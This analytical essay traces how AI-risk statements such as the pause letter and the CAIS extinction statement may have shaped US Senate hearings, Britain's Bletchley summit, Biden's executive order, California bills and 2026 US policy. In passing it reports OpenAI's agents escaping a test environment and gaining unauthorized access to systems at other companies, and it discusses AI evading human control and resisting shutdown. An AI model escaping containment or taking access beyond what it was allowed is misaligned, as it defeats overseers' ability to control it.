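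Ten weeks later, Blumenthal no longer took extinction to mean unemployment. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of an AI that resists being switched off. He noted that many more experts than the day's three witnesses had mentioned this threat, probably referring to the CAIS statement. An observer who transcribed the relevant passages in *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing* had expected only a handful, but the hearing focused on existential risk to a surprising degree.

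The witnesses are an obvious alternative explanation. Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI, testified in May, followed in July by Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had warned about loss of control. Blumenthal told the July witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares. He also recalled that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary" and paid more attention to the idea of an out-of-control machine than to AI's benefits. The CAIS statement may have made senators more willing to invite such witnesses, but the subcommittee had planned further hearings before it came out.

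Blumenthal used the warning to argue for an AI agency and for licences for companies doing high-risk work. In his opening remarks in May, he had asked for transparency, limits on certain uses and legal liability, but had not mentioned an agency or licences. The CAIS statement was published between the two speeches, but later in the May hearing Altman had also proposed licences and Marcus a cabinet-level organisation. Blumenthal therefore more likely got the two proposals from the witnesses than from the statement.

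One part of Blumenthal's plan relates more closely to extinction. He wanted the agency to invest in research on countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", which a regulator concerned only with fraud or discrimination would not need. Warnings of extinction evidently influenced what he thought the agency should do, although Bengio and Russell could have persuaded him on their own.

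Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, drew a different lesson, naming workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July record. His "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI. He wanted Congress to act as urgently as Blumenthal did, so a senator could want urgent action without putting extinction first.

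The pause letter also figures in the record of the May hearing. Blumenthal submitted a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, dated 15 May, and letters from Stability AI, an engineers' association, a technology trade group and others. Their submission does not show that he agreed with them or that anyone read them. The subcommittee heard in person from at least one supporter of the letter, Marcus, whom PBS's *Watch live* identified as a signatory. But CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* contrasted the letter's demand with the consensus at the hearing that AI development would continue at a rapid pace. Senators were interested in the signatories' concerns but showed little support for a pause.

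Altman also had access to Congress that few other signatories had. The evening before he testified, he dined with dozens of lawmakers, and several told CNBC that he had impressed them. A politician who later repeated his warnings might have learned of them from the CAIS statement, the hearing or the dinner.

### After 2023

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged fears of extinction exaggerated. This is as good evidence of the warnings' reach as Sunak's quotation, since a committee seldom rebuts an argument that nobody in politics is making. It is also evidence that a warning can reach officials without persuading them. Sunak and the committee were responding to the same British debate, less than four months apart.

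The launch of the red-lines call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 does not count as a citation by the UN, because Maria Ressa was speaking as a journalist and campaigner. Governments that heard the proposal were not obliged to adopt it. Use of the term "red lines" would also be weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because Guterres had already used it at his press conference in June 2023, when he wanted governments to agree on limits such as a ban on autonomous weapons.

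The influence of the Statement on Superintelligence would be easier to trace, because it asks for a prohibition with two unusual conditions, broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A legislator who proposed a ban on those terms would almost certainly have taken them from the statement. A general call for caution about superintelligence would be much weaker evidence of its influence.

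Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" by name in August 2026, though he based his case for mandatory rules on recent incidents. ControlAI persuaded at least a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures, but their support for its campaign does not show that any of the five signed statements influenced them.

In November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. He had wanted new international mechanisms for AI since at least the summer of 2023, so the call is weak evidence that any later statement changed his mind. The deadline is newer, but it followed the escape of OpenAI's agents and the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation as well as the employees' letter.

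There seems to be no systematic count of how often legislators have cited any of these texts, and a simple search would be misleading. Searching for the exact CAIS sentence would find only the two speeches in the table that quote it word for word and miss Guterres and Blumenthal. Searching for "existential" would find Guterres, but also the British government's account of a meeting held before the statement existed and a remark by Ecuador's ambassador about robots in war.

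Totals would also rise because legislators were holding more debates on AI. A better count would compare the share of all AI speeches that raised extinction or loss of control in the months before and after each statement. It would also compare politicians with their own earlier speeches and record which experts had testified to them in between. Blumenthal's two hearings are too few to separate the effect of the CAIS statement from that of the witnesses, but a hundred such comparisons might be enough, because some legislators would have heard from Bengio or Russell in person and others would have seen only the headlines.

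## The statements and the 2023 safety summit

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement came out, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. Ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute later listed the summit among the things that followed the pause letter. The date of the announcement also suggests a link with the CAIS statement, though Britain had begun some of the work that led to the summit before either the statement or the pause letter came out.

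### From white paper to summit

The British government was already aware of existential risk when the pause letter appeared. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper presented to Parliament on 29 March, ministers proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covers. Their examples included "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which they classed as improbable but high in impact. The letter reached the press that same day, too late to have influenced the text. (The government updated the online version that summer, but the correction it listed concerned only the consultation questions.)

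This was half a sentence in a long paper about helping businesses to develop and use AI. Ministers did not want a new AI regulator or, at first, any new law.

| Date in 2023 | British step | Statements already public |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Government announces a taskforce on foundation models | None |
| 29 March | Government publishes the white paper | Pause letter, same day |
| 24 April | Taskforce receives £100 million | Pause letter |
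| 18 May | Sunak promises "guardrails" | Pause letter |
| 24 May | Sunak discusses "existential threats" with three company heads | Pause letter |
| 7 June | Government announces the summit | Pause letter, CAIS statement |
| 18 June | Taskforce gets a chair and a focus on safety research | Pause letter, CAIS statement |
| 4 September | Government publishes the summit's objectives | Pause letter, CAIS statement |
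| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | Pause letter, CAIS statement |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | Pause letter, CAIS statement |

The taskforce later became the centre of Britain's work on AI safety, but it began largely as an industrial project. Ministers wanted Britain to build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, published nearly four weeks after the pause letter, emphasised GDP, productivity and better public services. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for the public sector, with the first pilots within six months. They also wanted Britain to set an example on safety, partly because businesses and the public would be slow to adopt a technology they didn't trust. By late April, there was little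 sign that the pause letter had alarmed Sunak's government.

On 18 May 2023, Sunak was still talking about threats such as job losses and disinformation, in remarks reported in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), included existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* described this as the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged the existential risk.

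The CAIS statement came out six days later, so its publication cannot have caused the change. All three executives signed it and may have known by 24 May that it was coming. Even if one of them mentioned it in Downing Street, any effect would have come from their access to the prime minister, which they would have had without the statement.

### Eight days

The UK government announced the summit eight days after the CAIS statement, which was long enough to prepare an announcement but very little time to plan an international summit. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave no venue, no list of countries and no date more exact than "this autumn", which would fit a quick decision. However, officials had already gathered supportive quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and a Microsoft executive, and Sunak was about to raise the subject with President Biden at the White House,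 which suggests longer preparation. The announcement does not give the date of Sunak's decision. A memo or draft invitation from before 30 May would show that the CAIS statement did not cause the decision, though the statement could still have brought the announcement forward.

The pause letter is the better candidate on timing alone, because it had ten weeks to influence the decision. However, the April taskforce announcement counts against a quick effect. Between that announcement and the Downing Street meeting, Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the US Senate, and G7 leaders agreed in Hiroshima to take a shared approach to AI. Any of these events could have worried Sunak or given him the idea of a meeting.

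The statements had much more time to affect what the summit would be about. On 18 June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and made safety research ahead of the summit a key focus (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. This was a real change of purpose from April. But it had also begun by 24 May, when the company heads agreed to work with a taskforce that would "advance approaches to AI safety", so the CAIS statement could have sped the change up but did not start it.

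### Three roundtables out of four

The UK government narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that do not share human intentions. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for participants and the public, explains that officials were not playing down misinformation, bias or mass automation. Officials thought existing international bodies and national institutions could deal with those better.

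On the summit's first day, four of the eight roundtables dealt with risks. The UK government published the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) in its role as host, not as a statement of its own policy.

| Roundtable | Main concern | Connection with extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks | Possible, if an attack were severe enough |
| Unpredictable advances | Abilities that surprise even the developers | Indirect |
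| Loss of control | AI that evades human oversight | Direct |
| Integration into society | Elections, crime, rights and inequality | Little |

Three of the four roundtables therefore covered subjects that people who fear extinction care about, and critics could reasonably consider one roundtable a small share for everything else. But not all three are evidence that the statements influenced the agenda. Security officials would worry about chemical weapons and hacking even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Only the roundtable on loss of control dealt with a danger that had seldom been on a government's agenda before 2023.

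Its participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They also considered greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". The pause letter had made that idea famous seven months earlier and may have influenced the discussion, but the idea went no further than the discussion's summary.

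The letter's other demands are a better guide, because it asked for several things that a government could have adopted.

| Demand in the pause letter | What Britain did in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause, by moratorium if necessary | Nothing beyond the roundtable's discussion |
| New regulators | Rejected a new AI regulator in March |
| Tracking of computing power | No such measure in the summit's declaration |
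| Liability for harm | Considered it too soon to change the rules |
| Outside audits | Set up an institute to test new models |
| Public money for safety research | Turned much of the taskforce towards safety |

Britain came close to meeting the last two demands but did little about the first four. Those two did not require a law, and the leading labs had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the October speech that quoted the CAIS sentence, Sunak (2023) said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

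Ministers had chosen to wait before the pause letter came out, so that reluctance may not support the critics who said that talk of doomsday suits the industry by putting off regulation. The day after the CAIS statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". Sunak could host a summit without reversing that policy, which may be part of why the idea appealed to him.

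### "Catastrophic", but not "extinction"

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, from the most advanced models. They attributed some of the risk to problems with controlling the models and aligning them with human intent. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

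Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the word "catastrophic". He may have judged that fewer governments would sign if the wording were "extinction". "Catastrophic harm" could also mean a cyberattack on a power grid, so a government could sign without believing that AI might end humanity.

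Even so, the declaration went further than most governments had gone on their own. The three countries that had come close to raising extinction in the Security Council's July debate were not at Bletchley, but eight other council members were, and all eight signed a text about losing control of AI. Published warnings alone had not been enough to bring them to sign such a text, since the CAIS statement was already seven weeks old when the council met in July. Between July and November, a host government had drafted a text, invited them and lobbied them.

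The countries also listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, called all of these issues "critically important" and said dealing with them was urgent. Critics still thought the event too narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had objected in July to the term "frontier model". He called it a moving target that shielded existing models from regulation. People at the fourth roundtable used the language of the warnings to describe AI's known social risks, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

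The summit provides mixed evidence on the distraction hypothesis. Over the two days, ministers spent more time on misuse and control than on discrimination. But without the warnings there might have been no summit, in which case they would not have spent those days on discrimination either. The taskforce's funding is stronger evidence. Ministers had announced its £100 million for infrastructure and public-service projects, and the taskforce had less to spend on these when it turned to safety. If concern about catastrophe displaced anything there, it was mainly the adoption of AI. The new institute's remit also included bias and misinformation.

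### What persuaded Sunak

The government's own announcement is the best evidence that the CAIS statement had an effect. Officials wrote that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. They put this near the top, before the G7 and the meeting with company heads. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote the same day that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action. He was an outsider inferring this from the order of events, and people who already knew about the Downing Street meeting could have concluded otherwise.

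Governments use press releases to give the reasons they want to make public, and a warning from hundreds of experts is a respectable reason. Much of the rest of the announcement was about Britain. Officials said that the country ranked third in the world in AI, that leaving the European Union allowed it to act faster, and that the American company Palantir had chosen it for a European headquarters. They had wanted Britain to take a leading international role for some time. In the white paper, the government spoke of continuing to "lead the international conversation", and on 24 May Sunak told the company heads that Britain was well placed to do so.

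This ambition explains why Britain volunteered to host the summit, but not why the summit was about AI safety. A government that only wanted prestige could have hosted a summit on AI in medicine, which would have suited Sunak's optimism about the technology and offended nobody.

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains why other leaders were willing to come. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" in June, when they had recently read the one-sentence CAIS statement and had little idea how to respond to chatbots. Concern about new AI systems had also put AI on the G7's agenda before the statement. But chatbots raised worries about jobs, cheating and disinformation at least as much as about human extinction, so their release is a poor explanation for the summit's focus on misuse and loss of control.

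Private briefings by the companies fit the subject and the date better. Sunak's public language changed on the day he met three company heads, and he met a fourth two days later (UK government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023). The briefings and the CAIS statement are not fully separate causes, because the first three executives took part in both. Hundreds of people from outside those companies also signed the statement, including scientists with no commercial interest in AI.

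The statements' effect on his advisers is harder to assess. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, was advising on the taskforce by April and later helped prepare the summit. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, he named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest potential risks. That matches the agenda he had worked on, but we can't tell from this whether he held the view before the statements or took it from them.

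Critics have focused more on advisers who arrived later. Byline Times (2023) complained about the influence of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritise extinction risk. It pointed to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the taskforce's advisory board, whose organisation was also a partner for the summit. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a minister announced seven external advisers in September, including Christiano, Yoshua Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. The board did not exist in June, so neither Christiano nor Bengio can have influenced the June decision through it. They may well have influenced the agenda, and Bengio's signature on both statements could have helped bring him to the government's attention.

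Sunak may one day give a fuller account. He later became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, whose head was among those he met in May. That would give him an interest in remembering the company's warnings as wise, though a politician defending his record could have the same interest. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) sets out the official advice on the job.

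Britain would probably have sought some leading role in AI without the CAIS statement, and Sunak would have heard about existential risk anyway. The statement probably made it easier to build a summit around that risk and to defend that choice in public. It is harder to guess whether he would have held the same summit without it. I would estimate this differently if he had first mentioned existential threats in June instead of May.

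### After Bletchley

Sunak's AI Safety Institute took over from the taskforce and has outlasted his government. The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit. In 2025 a new British government renamed the British one the AI Security Institute, which moved the emphasis towards crime and national security. An institution with staff and a budget can continue without new warnings, so any influence the statements had on its founding could last long after people forgot them.

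The International AI Safety Report also originated at the Bletchley summit. Sunak had proposed a panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, inspired by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The UK government listed the plan among the summit's results, and Bengio became chair of the writing group. The first full report appeared in January 2025. Guterres and von der Leyen had both suggested similar bodies earlier in 2023, so the idea cannot be traced to a statement with no mention of a panel. However, Bengio's appointment gave a prominent signatory of both 2023 statements a regular official way to inform governments about the risks.

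Attention to catastrophe faded sooner at the summits themselves. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration that built on Bletchley, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Britain, which had started the series, and the United States declined to sign its main declaration, which was about inclusive and sustainable AI. India's meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit, and Switzerland plans to hold the next one, called simply the AI Summit, in Geneva in 2027.

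Public opinion probably doesn't explain why later summits moved away from safety, since concern about AI in the United States barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Each host chose a theme that suited its own interests. France has AI companies to promote, and India wanted to talk about development. This fits the view that Britain's priorities and Sunak's own conviction were major reasons extinction risk was on the agenda in 2023. The red-lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence both came out in the autumn before the New Delhi summit, but the summit's theme did not return to safety. Governments plan such meetings far ahead, however, so India may have had little opportunity to change the theme.

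The declaration that the UK government published at Bletchley left later hosts free to change the summit's topic. The participating countries said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would limit harmful capabilities. But the countries set no deadlines or penalties for developers, and their only plan with a date was to meet again in 2024. They also did not specify anything that AI must never do. The red-lines campaign later asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

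## The statements and American executive action and legislation

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies that trained very large AI models to tell the US government about them. Britain had imposed no such duty. The pause letter had included a similar request seven months earlier, but much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on the day he returned to office.

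In 2026 Trump's own administration took up the subject, amid new warnings and a run of alarming incidents. Researchers can therefore look for the statements' influence on American policy under two presidents with very different views of regulation.

### From a meeting to an order

Biden discussed AI with his science advisers in early April 2023, within a week of the pause letter's publication. Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*, reported that Biden said companies must address the risks to society, the economy and national security. The letter probably did not prompt the meeting, because aides seldom arrange one in a few days and OpenAI had announced GPT-4 only three weeks earlier.

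On 4 May Vice President Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Beaver County Radio's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. The White House account (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

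The White House met with AI executives 26 days before the CAIS statement. The pause letter had been public for five weeks, so it could have prompted the invitation, but the press secretary described Biden's preparation in terms of a product, ChatGPT. She told reporters that aides had briefed him extensively on it and that he knew how it worked, according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. Officials also urged the executives to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, and a federal framework for managing AI risks, from January 2023. Both came out before the pause letter, and the first came out before ChatGPT, so the statements are not needed to explain the administration's work on bias and privacy.

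Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would test whether new models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, show bias, control physical systems or "self-replicate". The commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then on the market. The pause letter had also used GPT-4 as its threshold, but this does not show that it influenced the commitments, since anyone writing rules for the next generation would start from the best existing models. The letter had asked companies to stop training such models, which the commitments did not require.

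Self-replication is the item closest to the fear of losing control, but it has an obvious source other than the statements. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published two weeks before the pause letter, described an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. At least one company had already arranged the kind of test it was now promising. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* praised the tests for self-replication and hoped that binding rules would follow. In September, eight more companies accepted the same terms, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

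By July officials were already drafting an executive order, as they disclosed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden signed it on 30 October. Its full text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), includes reporting rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual sums a computer performs. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests, including any on self-replication. Owners of a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report where it was and how much power it had. The two limits fit together:

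10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

A cluster at the limit could train a reportable model in under two weeks at its theoretical maximum speed, but real training runs are less efficient and take longer.

The pause letter had called for governments to track large pools of computing power, and Biden's reporting requirement is the closest any federal rule comes to a specific demand in the five statements. But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of that, so a company could have used considerably more computing power than GPT-4 required without having to file a report.

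He also included loss of control in the definition of the models that concerned him most, which covered those that could help amateurs make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order's statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and national security, but not extinction.

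| Concern | Company commitments, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | None | Compulsory reports on models and computing clusters |
| Loss of control | Tests for self-replication and control of physical systems | Compulsory reports on any tests for self-replication |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests and shared information | Compulsory reports on tests, plus new standards |
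| Bias and discrimination | Tests, published results and research | Enforcement of existing law and further safeguards |
| Fraud and fakes | Watermarks or other marks of origin | Guidance on labelling AI content |
| Privacy | Research | Tools that protect personal data |
| Jobs | Support for training workers | Job training and a say for workers |

### Fake dogs and a submarine

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led this work, gave the fullest account of what had moved the president, telling Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Biden had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into a fake conversation. The fakes led him to make labelling a priority, and he wanted to protect older Americans from calls in which a scammer imitates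 a relative. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about.

The film can't have started the policy. It opened on 12 July, nine days before the White House confirmed that it was developing an order. Fortune (2023) noted that the order had been months in the making and that Biden's alarm predated the film.

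None of the officials Boak and O'Brien quoted mentioned a signed warning. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden saying that "we can't move at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. His science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, similarly described him in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) as wanting to understand the technology and then turning immediately to its consequences.

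Testimony of this sort favours vivid stories, and aides promoting an order would rather talk about a fake image of a dog than an open letter. Voice cloning explains the guidance on labelling, but neither it nor a film explains the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Whoever proposed that threshold had been thinking about large training runs in technical detail.

Former president Barack Obama also helped draft the executive order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

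### What the order did for present harms

The content of Biden's order shows little sign that warnings of extinction distracted American officials. Biden devoted separate principles to workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, as organised groups had pressed him to do. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in the week of 13 July and rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting people, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union also met officials to press for algorithmic tools that would "work for all of us and not just a few", as one of its directors put it to Boak and O'Brien.

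Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), thought the length of the 111-page order suggested an effort to paper over tension between Washington's rival AI factions. If so, the order was long because it gave both the people worried about catastrophe and the people worried about discrimination what they wanted.

A provision's length doesn't show how forceful it is, though. An official told reporters that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines. The reports on large models were compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, while companies could ignore the guidance on labelling. The provisions closest to the statements were therefore firmer in both their deadlines and their legal force. The legal basis explains part of the difference, since a defence law is poorly suited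 to dealing with biased hiring software, and discrimination was already illegal under other laws. The difference also doesn't show that the items on bias would have had earlier deadlines if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revoked order had lasted less than 15 months. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation. The revocation ended both the compulsory reports and the civil rights provisions, so it was a loss for critics of the industry as well as for people worried about extinction.

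### Staff, donors and California

The technical provisions could have reached the White House through people whose concern about advanced AI did not depend on an open letter. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traces links between the administration and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two officials it names, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, joined the administration around early 2021, two years before the pause letter. Matheny left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order and that its staff had recommended reporting rules like those Biden adopted.

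Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which makes the match between the order and the statements harder to interpret. When the same network supports both a public warning and the experts who advise a government, the warning and the policy will resemble each other even if no official reads the warning. The resemblance also does not show that these officials were acting for a donor, because someone who already feared powerful AI might take the grant, sign the statement and join the government out of that same fear.

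The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that organised one of the statements, openly co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047. In California, this means that it helped to develop the bill and campaign for it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and its computing threshold was the same as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm.

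People who had signed the one-sentence CAIS statement on extinction risk disagreed about SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the CAIS statement. This disagreement suggests that Dan Hendrycks was wise to leave policies out of the statement.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that singling out the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He didn't dismiss catastrophic risk, and he asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill.

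Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. Wiener had dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

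The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The youth-led group Encode, which later supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, sponsored both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Working on a bill for two years, and rewriting it after a veto to try again, takes organisations like these, not just signatures. The CAIS statement may have made legislators in Sacramento more willing to listen to the center, but it would be difficult to separate that effect from the effect of having lobbyists there.

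### The second case

By the summer of 2026 a different administration was changing course, and it had begun before the employees of AI companies published their letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump postpones signing a draft order on advanced AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
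| September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for a slowdown |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 16 September | House members from both parties ask their leaders for AI guardrails |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes principles for legislation |
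| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord |

The June order invited companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The limit in the draft was 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Holland & Knight (2026) called the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach, and Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* described it similarly. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order. It was weaker in that it contained no licences, compulsory tests or government power to stop a release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

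The employees' letter came eight weeks too late to have caused any of this. The White House linked the order to software flaws that models like Anthropic's Mythos had found. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) likewise explained it as preparation for criminals having the same tools. The timing, content and testimony all suggest that the models' capabilities prompted the order.

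In another letter that June, more than 30 people from industry and universities made the opposite request, asking the administration to free an Anthropic model. They cited international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks (Kelley 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). The government could therefore have found expert signatures to support either decision.

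The accord of 29 September did not include the international effort on pacing tools that the employees had requested in their July letter. Its terms covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board on AI safety and wanted data centres to expand rapidly, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These terms suggest that the letter had little influence on the administration.

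One provision suggests that recent incidents were a cause. The companies agreed to protections against AI gaining unauthorized access to systems, as OpenAI's agents had done at two or more companies that summer. The House members who wrote to their leaders in September also had incidents in mind, urging Congress to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

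The letter's influence is easier to see inside the industry. Amodei called for a slowdown within two months of it, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The title of Amodei's November essay, discussed below, echoes the employees' phrase. Some of the signatories worked for these men, and executives have reason to listen to staff who are hard to replace. But Amodei had signed the CAIS statement three years earlier, and in June he had published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the same month Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism. The employees may have affected his wording and timing more than his opinions.

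In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei traced his concern back to research on AI risks in 2016 and argued that the size of the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. This limited pause would be up to half as long as the one proposed in the 2023 letter, but it would recur with each big advance and apply only to AI that builds AI.

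Sanders and Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the American measure closest in subject to the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition 11 months earlier. The bill would be stronger evidence of borrowing if it also repeated the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban.

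In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is closer to the employees' worry about automated AI development and to Amodei's proposal. By then at least three sources had presented the idea to legislators.

### Four other causes

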